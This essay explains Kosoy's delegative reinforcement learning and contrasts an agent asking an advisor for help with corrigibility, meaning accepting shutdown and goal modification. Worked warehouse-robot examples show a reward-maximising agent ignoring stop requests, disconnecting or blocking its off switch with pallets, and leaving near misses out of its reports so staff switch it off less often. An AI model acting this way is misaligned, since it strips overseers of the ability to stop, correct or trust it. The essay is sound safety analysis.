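# Deference for safe exploration versus acceptance of shutdown and modification

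## Asking for advice, accepting shutdown and accepting new goals

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer system that learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This works badly where an error may be impossible to undo, as in surgery or flying a spacecraft, so some researchers have designed agents that hand control to a person when they do not yet know whether an action is safe. The person is called the advisor, and handing over control is called delegation.

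Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved for one such design that the number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, so an agent that plans ten thousand times further ahead needs only about ten times as much help. Over a long enough life, it acts alone nearly all the time. The theorem does not cover whether it will still let people switch it off or change its goal at that point, and its earlier habit of asking for help is a poor guide to whether it will.

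### What "deference" covers

Deference here means any policy of leaving a decision to a person. It includes at least three behaviours: asking which action to take, stopping when a person says to (shutdown), and letting a person replace the agent's goal while it keeps running (modification). An agent decides for itself when to ask for advice, and it asks because the answer will help it get more reward. Shutdown and modification happen when people choose, which may be when the agent has nothing to gain from either.

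Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term corrigibility for cooperating with outside correction. They describe a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates attempts to "alter or turn off the system" and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they have broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems, but the paper does not list asking for advice among these behaviors.

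Hudson (2025) observes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that shutdown can be thought of as a change of goal, and a change of goal as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another. It is still useful to separate the two when testing a design, because a modified machine keeps all its old abilities and uses them for something else, while a machine that has been shut down does nothing. Judged by the old goal, the modified machine may be harmless or a good deal worse than an idle one.

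Hudson gives three reasons why people might want to change an agent's goal: they specified it wrongly, the agent learned a correct specification badly, or they now want something different. Advice about which actions are dangerous does little to address any of these. In Kosoy's theorem, the agent is uncertain about how the world responds to its actions and how the advisor behaves, but the reward function is the same under every hypothesis it considers, so nothing it learns can give it a reason to doubt its goal.

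An agent with some uncertainty about its goal won't necessarily accept modification either. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. Such a system would have reason to investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist being turned off, because that would stop it from drugging people, even though its programmers might have expected that expressing dissatisfaction would be enough to stop it. The system learns the details of its goal from people, but they can no longer withdraw the goal.

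### States, rewards and beliefs in a warehouse

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Kosoy assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1.

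A warehouse robot that moves boxes earns a reward of 0.8 in each round it works. Staff can ask it to stop. Once off, it earns 0 per round and cannot turn itself back on. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives an earlier example of this kind, in which a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, for a reward of 0. These interruptions make outdoor work look less attractive than the robot's designers intended, so the robot has more reason to stay inside and sort.

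Discounting settles how much the future counts. The agent multiplies a reward that lies n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred rounds away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a hundred rounds. Kosoy also multiplies the whole sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average:

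value = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

For any γ, a lifetime of work is worth 0.8 to the robot on this scale, and a lifetime in the off state is worth 0. A hundred rounds of work followed by shutdown is worth about 0.51 at γ = 0.99.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the present state and perhaps the history. The optimal policy has the highest expected value, and regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best policy for its true environment would have gotten. Hudson calls the reward function and the discount factor together the agent's goal, so modifying the robot means replacing that pair with another.

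The robot starts out uncertain which Markov decision process it is in. Its belief is a set of probabilities over several hypotheses, which it revises as evidence comes in. Suppose it thinks the floor of the north bay is equally likely to be sound or to be so weak that the robot would fall through and never work again. A loaded trolley always gets across a sound floor, but gets across a weak one only one time in ten. When the robot sees a trolley get across, its probability that the floor is sound rises from 50 to about 91 per cent, and a second crossing raises it to 99. An agent is confident when its beliefs have narrowed so far that advice would no longer change what it does.

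This framework gives the off switch no special status. As a result, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) explain in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless it expects a return of exactly 0 from continuing. The warehouse robot expects 0.8 per round, so it gains by preventing shutdown. If it instead expected -0.2 per round, it would gain by getting itself switched off.

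The same reasoning applies to changing the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*. It still uses U to evaluate switching to U*, and the switch usually scores badly. More knowledge does not remove the conflict, because the agent may fully understand what its programmers wanted.

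Leike and colleagues also supply some evidence, from small grid-shaped worlds, that an algorithm can learn to avoid a hazard without learning to leave an off switch alone. They list safe exploration and safe interruptibility as separate problems and built a test for each. In the island test, a robot has to reach a goal without touching water, which breaks it and ends the episode. In the off-switch test, an agent walks through a warehouse corridor where it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it is held in place and loses 1 point per step until the episode ends. A button slightly out of the way disables the interruption. The learning algorithm A2C solved the island test, after entering the water more than a hundred times, but in the corridor it learned to press the button. A second algorithm, Rainbow, left the button alone, though this depended on a small change to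 how it recorded interrupted actions. These are toy worlds, and neither algorithm could ask anybody for help, so the result isn't direct evidence about delegation.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates these things more exactly by modelling shutdown as a chain of events. The agent acts, a person either asks it to shut down or does not, the agent responds, it either shuts down or does not, and the person ends up better or worse off. The agent's response and the shutdown are separate steps because an agent might comply while a copy it made earlier keeps running. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked. Carey and Everitt divide safe behaviour in this setting into obedience,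 vigilance and caution.

Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the person asks. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means that we set the request by hand, whether or not the person would otherwise have made it. Without it, an agent that made sure it never received a request would count as obedient, since it would never have refused one.

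A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it, given the information they have. The agent must keep the person vigilant. A warehouse robot that sends false reports about the state of the aisles would violate this requirement without disobeying anyone.

Caution means that shutting the agent down would do no harm, meaning that the person's expected utility if shutdown happened is at least 0, the neutral level. Carey and Everitt add this condition because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed person would decline to switch it off.

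Together the three conditions guarantee that the person does not lose by having the agent around. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. If the person does not ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Either way the person does no worse than under shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown has an expected value of at least 0.

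Avoiding irreversible mistakes belongs under caution. In the literature on delegation, a trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost, and an agent that avoids traps leaves less permanent damage. Carey and Everitt suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects as a practical route to caution. But avoiding traps is not the same as being cautious. They measure caution by the person's utility, whereas a trap is a loss in the agent's own reward, so a robot whose reward counts only boxes moved could crush a crate of irreplaceable records without entering a trap. Caution also depends on what would happen if the agent were shut down at that moment. A robot holding a heavy pallet over an aisle has not entered a trap, because it can set the pallet down a minute later, but it is not cautious if the pallet would fall on somebody when the power went off.

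Accepting shutdown is a form of obedience, which a robot can have without being safe, and vice versa. One robot might never drive onto a doubtful floor or leave a load in the air, so shutting it down would hurt nobody, but it has disconnected the receiver for the stop signal. Another might stop the instant staff ask, even with half a tonne of tins above their heads. Shutdown also poses a problem for designs built around traps, because the off state fits the definition of a trap, taking the robot from 0.8 per round to 0 permanently.

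Recent papers differ on whether to treat these matters together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out separate requirements for yielding to shutdown and for avoiding irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved. It argues that honest communication alone is not enough to prevent such actions, because a truthful message can still omit something crucial. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines asking for advice with accepting shutdown. Its agent yields to a mentor at the first sign of a catastrophic event, and the mentor may then redirect the agent or shut it down. But a mechanism inside the agent triggers this handover, so it does not cover cases where staff want the robot to stop and nothing has triggered the mechanism. The paper also concedes that a mentor who overrides the original agent may be unable to stop a successor.

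### Two questions for a confident agent

An agent that is still learning can comply with a request for reasons that will not last. If staff tell the robot to stop while it is unsure about the floor, the request may be evidence that the floor is weak, and stopping may be the best way to protect its future reward. Once the robot is 99 per cent sure about the floor and everything else relevant to its work, it learns almost nothing useful from a request to stop. Its behaviour then depends on what its goal specifies about shutdown. The useful way to test a design is therefore to see how a confident agent responds.

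**Does the confident agent accept shutdown?** When staff ask the robot to stop, it should enter the off state and give up the 0.8 per round it could have kept earning. It should also do nothing beforehand to make the request less likely or to provoke one. Shutting down in the right cases is not enough. Carey and Everitt describe a policy that shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user values, but that also manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says. If the user's wishes changed so that they simply wanted the agent to obey, the same policy would leave them worse off than if it had shut down.

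**Does the confident agent accept modification?** Suppose the staff decide that clear aisles matter more than moved boxes, so they want to replace the robot's reward function. The robot would keep running and keep its skills and its knowledge of the building, but its present reward function may value a round spent clearing aisles at far less than 0.8, possibly at nothing. To pass, the robot must still let the staff make the change, and it must not hide the behaviour that made them want it.

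## Delegative reinforcement learning: asking in order to avoid traps

A learning agent with a good performance guarantee does almost as well over a long life as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Its total shortfall, called regret, may keep growing, but more slowly than its planning horizon, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy opens with a pair of environments in which no agent can achieve this in both.

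In one of them, the agent starts in state s₁ and earns 1 per round for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The other environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and nothing it observes before acting reveals this.

Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability p and b otherwise. Its chance of immediate ruin is 1 − p in the environment where b is fatal, and p in the one where a is fatal. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the environments the agent has at least a 50 per cent chance of losing nearly everything in the first round. Its first action reveals which environment it is in, but by then it may be stuck. The warehouse robot would face the same choice if it knew that one of two bays had a rotten floor but not which one.

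State s₂ is a trap. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes total regret grow at least in proportion to the horizon, so a longer horizon does not reduce the loss per round.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the environment contains no traps, or by dividing the agent's life into episodes. Some episodic models return the agent to its starting state after each episode. Others leave it where it is but judge each episode only by what was still possible when it began. On that measure, a robot that gets trapped in a basement in its third episode has no regret from the fourth onwards, since no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they come across, because they try actions at random to learn.

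An agent can avoid a trap it has never seen only if it gets knowledge of the trap from something other than its own experience. People have that knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. Kosoy therefore lets the agent learn from a person doing the task. The idea goes back to Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in 1997. When Kosoy took it up in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, there were few theoretical results about it. Kosoy knew of no one else who had proved a regret bound for an agent that relies on prior knowledge or human intervention to avoid traps.

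### Safe actions and sane advisors

The definitions start from V(s, γ), the highest value the agent can get from state s when its discount factor is γ, and Q(s, a, γ), the highest value it can get from s if it takes action a first. Both use the normalised scale on which a lifetime of work is worth 0.8 to the warehouse robot.

Kosoy then lets γ approach 1, so that the agent looks further ahead. V and Q approach limits, V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a), which always exist when there are finitely many states and actions. Only permanent losses remain in the limit. If the robot stands idle for a hundred rounds and then goes back to work, it loses about 0.51 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.008 at γ = 0.9999. If it falls through the floor, it loses nearly all of the 0.8, however close γ is to 1.

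An action is safe in a given state if no other action there has a higher Q⁰. In symbols, the set of safe actions is

A⁰(s) = the actions a that maximise Q⁰(s, a).

This is a weak sense of "safe", because a safe action keeps the best long-run value achievable but doesn't ensure that the agent achieves it. A robot that stands idle forever earns nothing, yet it takes only safe actions, because idling for one more round never makes that value unachievable. Kosoy therefore also needs a set of long-run optimal actions, those that maximise Q for every γ above some threshold.

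An advisor is sane, for some small number ε, if two things hold in every state:

- the advisor takes only safe actions;
- the advisor takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

With ε = 0.1, an employee could waste time almost nine times out of ten and still qualify, as long as they never did anything irreversible.

Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required the advisor to take the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) required only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal one with some positive probability. The guarantee also became weaker. Over n rounds, the bound on total regret rose from the order of n^(2/3) to the order of n^(3/4), or from about 460 to 1,000 at 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This is only a rough measure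 of the effect of a less competent advisor, because the settings differ in other ways, such as the agent in the earlier post being unable to see its own rewards.

Suppose the robot's motor is certain to fail permanently one day, whatever anybody does. Every state then has a limiting value of 0, so every action ties for the maximum, and a definition of safety based on that limit counts even driving onto a rotten floor as safe. To describe traps for such a machine, we have to fix the discount factor. An action is then a trap to the extent that it loses value the robot could still have had.

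The agent has its ordinary actions and one extra action, written ⊥, for delegating. When it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, and the agent observes that action and the resulting state. Under the model's assumptions, an action has the same effect whoever takes it, and delegating changes nothing else in the world.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each pairs a rule for how the world responds to actions with a rule for how the advisor behaves. Kosoy requires the advisor in each pair to be sane for the world in that pair. This requirement gives the agent access to human knowledge, because it makes anything the advisor might do safe under every hypothesis. The agent can therefore find out whether an action is safe by working out whether the advisor might take it.

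The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities.
2. In each round, it looks up a long-run optimal action for the drawn hypothesis, choosing one that the advisor in that hypothesis takes with a probability greater than ε.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor in any of them would never take the action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
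4. It observes the new state, along with the advisor's choice if it delegated, and revises its probabilities.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it has no plan to follow until the next draw. In the meantime, it takes any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if there is no such action.

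Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it for a while is an established method called posterior sampling. Kosoy added the check in step 3, which the agent calculates internally. It involves the advisor only when the check fails. The agent can take an action without having watched the advisor take it in the same place. For example, it can drive down an aisle it has never seen anyone use if all its remaining hypotheses imply that staff would be willing to drive there.

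In the north bay example, the robot thinks the floor is equally likely to be sound or weak. If the floor is sound, the staff member acting as advisor drives across half the time and takes the long way round otherwise. If it is weak, the advisor always takes the long way. When the robot draws the weak-floor hypothesis, it takes the long way without delegating, because the advisor might do that whether the floor is sound or weak. When it draws the sound-floor hypothesis, it wants to cross, but it delegates because an advisor who knew the floor was weak would never cross.

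If the advisor drives across, the probability of a weak floor drops to zero and the robot never asks about that floor again. If the advisor goes round, the probability of a sound floor falls from 50 per cent to 33, and further detours lower it to 20 and then 11. Seven detours in a row bring it below 1 per cent. With η = 0.01, the robot then discards the hypothesis that the floor is sound and always takes the long way. An advisor on a sound floor would make seven detours in a row once in 128 times, and the robot would lose only time by wrongly avoiding the floor.

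Discarding a hypothesis can also be dangerous. If the robot sees two loaded trolleys cross the floor before it has asked anyone, the hypothesis that the floor is weak becomes just improbable enough to discard, and the robot drives across without asking. When the floor really is weak, two trolleys still get across one time in a hundred, and in those cases the robot falls through.

Kosoy accepts these errors as "calculated risks". Without the threshold, the agent would have to delegate for as long as any hypothesis, however improbable, ruled an action out. The chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most about η(N − 1), or 1 per cent for the robot's two hypotheses.

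### The bounds

Write α for 1 − γ, so that the planning horizon is 1/α rounds, and A for the number of ordinary actions. Kosoy's theorem is that the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C × [ηN + t/T + √(αT ln N / η) + (αT ln N / η²)(1/ε + A)]

where C is a fixed constant and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. One such mistake lowers the normalised value by roughly αt.

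Each term corresponds to a way of losing reward. The term ηN covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, in which case the proof uses the worst-case loss. The term t/T comes from the joins between intervals, because a plan that suited one hypothesis may leave the agent in a bad state for the next. Each join loses about αt of reward, and about 1/(αT) intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, so the total loss from joins is about t/T.

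The square root covers reward that the agent loses by following a mistaken hypothesis. This loss cannot go on for long, because if the mistaken plan earns something different from what the right plan would have earned, the rewards are evidence against the hypothesis. The last term covers reward lost while the agent delegates, since a sane advisor may do something safe but pointless.

The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns something from each one. The agent delegates to check a planned action only when the advisor would take that action with probability above ε under one hypothesis and never under another, and each hypothesis has probability at least η. The advisor's choice therefore changes the relative odds of the two hypotheses. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields, on average, information of at least the order of ηε. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent's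 initial uncertainty is ln N, and it can't gain more information than that, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε).

The bound is loose. For the robot's two hypotheses and η = 0.01, the exact expression in the proof gives a little over 300 delegations, but the robot in the example needs at most seven if it learns only from the advisor's choices.

The designer chooses η and T. In the corollary to the theorem, Kosoy makes η shrink in proportion to α^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to α^(−1/4). All four terms of the bound then shrink at the same rate, with two results:

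- normalised regret falls as α^(1/4);
- the number of delegations grows as α^(−1/4).

Ignoring constants, this gives the following figures for two values of α.

| α | Planning horizon (rounds) | Discard threshold η | Interval T (rounds) | Normalised regret | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

The agent with the shorter horizon delegates about once in a thousand rounds, and the agent with the longer horizon about once in a million. The agent with the longer horizon also has to be more cautious, reducing a hypothesis's probability to 1 per cent before discarding it, rather than 10 per cent.

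Again ignoring constants, the chance of more than K delegations at α = 0.0001 is at most about 0.1 + 10/K. Raising K shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the 0.1, which accounts for cases where the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. Kosoy's proof doesn't limit how often the agent delegates in those cases.

The constants are also far from negligible. For regret, the factor in front of α^(1/4) is C multiplied by

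[N⁶ (ln N) (1/ε + A) (t + 1)]^(1/4).

With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, the expression in brackets has a fourth root of about 134. Normalised regret cannot exceed 1, so even if C were 1, the bound would rule nothing out for horizons shorter than about 320 million rounds. The result is best read as describing how regret and delegation scale as agents plan further ahead, and it does not give a usable estimate for a particular warehouse.

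The agent also could not get the same guarantee by delegating in every round. Kosoy gives the example of a task where every action is safe. An advisor who picks actions at random then counts as sane, and an agent that always deferred to that advisor would keep losing a fixed share of the available reward, however long its horizon. The agent in the theorem ends up doing better than its advisor, because it learns from the advisor what to avoid and uses its own rewards and observations to find the best of the remaining actions.

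### Finite models and a fixed horizon

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. If the north bay's floor is strong when dry but gives way when wet, and none of the robot's hypotheses accounts for water, the guarantee does not apply. Lacking a true hypothesis is a common problem for agents that learn by updating probabilities over models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also call a finite set of possible environments unrealistic in many real-world scenarios.

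The algorithm is also not "anytime": the designer has to choose the discount factor in advance and set η and T to suit it. A robot tuned for 10,000 rounds discards hypotheses when their probability falls below 10 per cent. If its owners later decide to run it for another 100 million rounds, it will already have taken risks that were reasonable only for the shorter horizon. The theorem does not cover an agent that becomes more cautious as its horizon grows.

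### Could a person be a sane advisor?

Kosoy requires a sane advisor, which may be slow and clumsy but never, in any state, takes an action that loses long-run value. Kosoy admitted in 2017 that this requirement, in a version that also allowed for corrupt states, was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world".

Dangers that are already under way make it harder still. Suppose the warehouse has a slow gas leak that could ignite in any round. Each round of delay risks permanent loss, so only the most effective response to the leak is safe, and an advisor who needs the robot's help to find that response cannot be sane. The standard model therefore can't be used to study an AI whose job is to prevent a catastrophe that people could not prevent alone. Kosoy worked on a variant for that case but left it out of the 2019 paper, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine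 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work.

In 2018 the researcher Jessica Taylor asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. A person working beside a powerful AI would have to understand much of what the AI was doing, including its model of the world, to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best action.

Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. People who act sanely on their own may not do so when they take over from a machine halfway through a job. They wouldn't know the machine's reasoning, even if it had done exactly what they would have done. For example, the robot might have parked a pallet against a rack because one of the rack's uprights was cracked. An employee who takes over might think the pallet is badly parked, move it, and bring down the rack.

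Kosoy's remedy was for the advisor to keep a "diary" that records the reasons for each step as fully as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so writing in it is an action, and the agent may take only actions the advisor might take. If staff never prop a pallet against a damaged rack without noting why, the robot cannot prop one there without a note either, and whoever takes over can read the note. Kosoy would also build in the assumption that diary entries have no side effects on the rest of the world.

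Taylor thought the problem went further, because an AI also changes the world in ways the advisor may not understand. For example, an AI might build a nuclear reactor beside an advisor who does not know how reactors work. The AI could first write its plan in the diary, but Taylor said the proposal then amounted to transparency, meaning that an AI's reasoning should be open to inspection. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in not having to add transparency separately. An advisor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the agent would not build one either.

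This remained a sketch, as the 2019 paper does not contain the formal analysis Kosoy wanted, which would treat the advisor as a learning agent too. The sketch also depends on a strong assumption about what people write. The agent may write anything that the advisor might write, and people sometimes write explanations that are convincing but wrong. By definition, a sane advisor would never write one that could lead to disaster. The theorem could then apply, but only because the assumption excludes the case that worried Taylor.

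The model also requires the advisor to be available at every moment, since the agent may delegate in any round. If a robot made ten decisions a second, a person would have a tenth of a second to respond. Treating each second as a single large action would solve this, but Kosoy acknowledged that it has a drawback. The bounds depend on the number of possible actions and on the advisor's chance of finding the optimal one. With four actions per decision, a sequence of ten decisions has more than a million possible forms, and an advisor who finds the optimal action one time in ten would find ten in a row about once in ten billion attempts.

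### What ends and what persists

As evidence comes in, the agent discards hypotheses until those that remain agree that the advisor might take each action the agent plans. It then stops asking, because the check in step 3, which it still runs every round, no longer fails. If only the true hypothesis is left, the check cannot fail, because the agent plans only actions that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε. The agent is then confident and has no further use for the delegation action.

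The ban on actions that the advisor would never take is permanent. If staff never drive onto floors with a certain kind of crack, a robot that has kept the true hypothesis will still avoid such floors in its ten-millionth round, even if no one is watching and it doesn't remember being told to. The ban follows from the robot's model of the advisor, which it keeps using after it stops consulting the advisor.

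However, the ban covers only actions the advisor would *never* take, and it applies to each action separately. With ε = 0.1, the robot may take ten actions in a row, each of which staff would choose in slightly more than one case out of ten. Staff would carry out that exact sequence about once in ten billion attempts, while the robot could do so every morning. Kosoy's assumptions guarantee that the sequence leads into no trap, but a person watching it might find it entirely unfamiliar.

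In the model, the advisor also cannot take control unless the agent takes the action ⊥, and a confident agent never does. A staff member who dislikes what the robot is doing can shout or wave, but the robot treats this as one more observation about the state of the warehouse.

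## The delegating agent with an off switch

Kosoy does not discuss off switches, but the paper's definitions are precise enough to work out what the warehouse robot would do with one. The answer depends on whether the robot can ignore a request to stop, can disconnect the switch, or has no control over it. The calculations for these three cases use Kosoy's definitions but are not results from the paper.

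As before, the robot earns 0.8 per round at work and 0 once it is off for good.

### A request the robot can ignore

Staff ask the robot to stop. It can comply, which takes it to the off state, or ignore them and carry on working. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the values of the two actions approach

Q⁰(asked, comply) = 0

Q⁰(asked, ignore) = 0.8

Ignoring the request is therefore the only safe action in Kosoy's sense. Complying is a trap, like driving onto a rotten floor, so a sane advisor never complies with a request to stop.

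The theorem's assumption of a sane advisor therefore excludes any employee who would switch the robot off when asked. The assumption also means the robot does not delegate when the request arrives. It plans to ignore the request, and the plan passes its check because the advisor would also ignore the request under every hypothesis.

Threatening to use force makes little difference. If staff respond to a refusal by cutting the building's power 99 times out of 100, ignoring them is still worth 0.008 to the robot, while complying is worth 0. Kosoy's rewards never fall below 0, so continuing can't be worth less than being off. Even if staff always cut the power, the robot does slightly better by ignoring them because it gets in one more round of work.

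Kosoy's definition of a trap rules out an advisor who accepts permanent shutdown, but a sane advisor may accept a temporary stop. If staff always restart the robot eventually, the off state is not a trap, and complying has a limiting value of 0.8. The robot still refuses, because it plans whatever earns the most reward in the long run and a pause reduces that reward. At γ = 0.999, a pause of a hundred rounds lowers the robot's value from 0.8 to about 0.72.

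Staff can still shut the robot down if the request arrives while it is delegating for some other reason, such as uncertainty about a floor. The advisor then controls the robot for that round and can take the "comply" action. None of the robot's hypotheses allows for this, so updating its beliefs would require dividing by zero. Kosoy mentions that the algorithm's behaviour can be arbitrary at that point, and suggests going back to equal probabilities as one option. That behaviour makes no difference here because the robot is already off. These opportunities become rarer as the robot learns, and disappear once it is confident.

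### A switch the robot can disconnect

In the second case, staff do not ask. In each round they switch the robot off with probability 0.01, unless it has disconnected the switch. If it never does, its chance of still running after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which gives

value of leaving the switch connected = 0.8 × (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.99γ)

At γ = 0.999 this is about 0.07. Disconnecting the switch at once is worth 0.8, more than ten times as much.

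The table assumes that disconnecting the off switch takes the robot ten rounds, during which it earns nothing and may be switched off.

| Planning horizon (rounds) | Leaving the switch connected | Spending ten rounds disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.72 |

A robot that plans only ten rounds ahead leaves its off switch connected, because disconnecting it would take up most of that time. The robot disconnects the switch if it plans a hundred or more rounds ahead. Kosoy's guarantee becomes stronger as the planning horizon grows, so it is most useful for the agents that would gain most from disconnecting the switch.

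If the robot can disconnect the switch instantly, even a short delay is unsafe. Leaving the switch connected for one more round has a limiting value of 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, compared with 0.8 for disconnecting it now. Because this small loss is permanent, a sane advisor would disconnect the switch at the first opportunity.

Real staff don't disconnect the off switch, so a robot that assumes they are sane may wrongly conclude that nobody uses it. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses: staff switch it off in 1 per cent of rounds, or they never use the switch. It expects a sane advisor to disconnect the switch under the first hypothesis, but not to bother under the second. When the robot samples the first hypothesis, it plans to disconnect the switch. It delegates to the advisor because an advisor under the second hypothesis would never disconnect it. The advisor picks up a box instead, and the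 robot infers that nobody uses the switch.

The robot then leaves the switch connected, and staff can turn the robot off whenever they like. This outcome depends on a false belief and on a detail of the hypotheses. If the robot had thought that an advisor might occasionally disconnect an unused switch, its check would have succeeded and it would have disconnected the switch without asking.

### A switch the robot cannot affect

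In the third case, the switch is in a locked room outside the building, and staff use it with probability 0.01 per round whatever the robot does. The robot can neither hasten nor delay shutdown, so the question of whether it accepts shutdown does not arise. The switch only shortens the robot's planning horizon, which at γ = 0.999 falls from 1,000 rounds to about 91. Every action also has a limiting value of 0, as with the motor that is certain to fail, so Kosoy's definition of safety no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

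However, a locked door doesn't stop the robot from influencing the staff who hold the key. They might read the robot's own reports before deciding whether to switch it off. They do so in 1 per cent of rounds if the reports include its near misses, and in 0.1 per cent if the robot leaves them out. At γ = 0.999, honest reporting is worth about 0.07, while leaving out the near misses is worth about 0.40.

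Here both kinds of report count as safe, because both have a limiting value of 0. But the second half of Kosoy's definition requires a sane advisor to take a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε. Only concealment is long-run optimal, so an advisor who always reports near misses fails this requirement. The robot cannot disobey, but it still undermines what Carey and Everitt call vigilance, because staff no longer have the information they need to decide when to stop it.

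### An advisor who obeys

The best argument for Kosoy's design is that it permanently bans actions the advisor would never take, whatever the robot's rewards are. If staff never disconnect the switch and the robot knows this, it won't disconnect the switch either, even though disconnecting it would raise the robot's value from 0.07 to 0.8.

The theorem no longer applies if the staff obey stop requests and leave the switch alone, because such staff do not count as sane. Part of the proof requires safe actions to keep the robot's expected limiting value constant, but obeying a single stop request lowers that value from 0.8 to 0.

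The algorithm might still behave well without the theorem. Suppose the designers give the robot accurate hypotheses, in which the advisor always complies with a request to stop and never tampers with the switch. The algorithm normally plans an action that is optimal in the long run and that the advisor sometimes takes. After a stop request, no action meets both conditions. The designers could let the robot plan the optimal action anyway, but still have it check whether the advisor would ever take that action. When staff ask the robot to stop, it plans to ignore them, finds that the advisor would never do so, and delegates to the advisor, who switches it off.

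That version of the robot obeys requests, but a switch it could disconnect makes it useless. Every round, the robot plans to disconnect the switch, the check fails, and it delegates. The advisor moves a box, which teaches the robot nothing because it already knew that the advisor would not disconnect the switch. Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations depends on each one providing some information, so it does not hold here. Ignoring constants, the theorem would have a robot with a horizon of 10,000 rounds delegate about ten times, but this one delegates every round until staff switch it off.

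A better modification is to restrict the robot's planning to the advisor's repertoire, meaning the actions the advisor takes with probability greater than ε in a given state. Under each hypothesis, the robot would look for the best policy that uses only these actions. After a stop request, the repertoire contains only "comply", so the robot complies without needing the advisor. While the switch is connected, the robot does its work, and it can still outperform the advisor by always choosing the best of the advisor's methods. If staff always report near misses, the robot reports them too. Once it is confident, it no longer needs to delegate, but it still accepts shutdown.

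The drawback is that the robot's regret, as Kosoy defines it, is large and permanent. At γ = 0.999 it earns 0.07 where the best policy for its environment earns 0.8, and the gap widens as the horizon grows. A guarantee for this robot would have to be relative to the best policy inside the repertoire. Kosoy has suggested a comparison of this kind, with the best policy consisting of "good enough" actions, to weaken the requirements on the advisor. The same change would allow the advisor to be obedient, but the new guarantee would need its own proof.

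Even then, the robot has a reason to get around the restriction, and it can do so by combining permitted actions. Staff never disconnect the stop-signal receiver, but they do park pallets near it, and a wall of ten pallets might block the signal. Staff would hardly ever build such a wall by chance, but the robot could build one on its first day and gain nearly as much as it would by cutting the wire.

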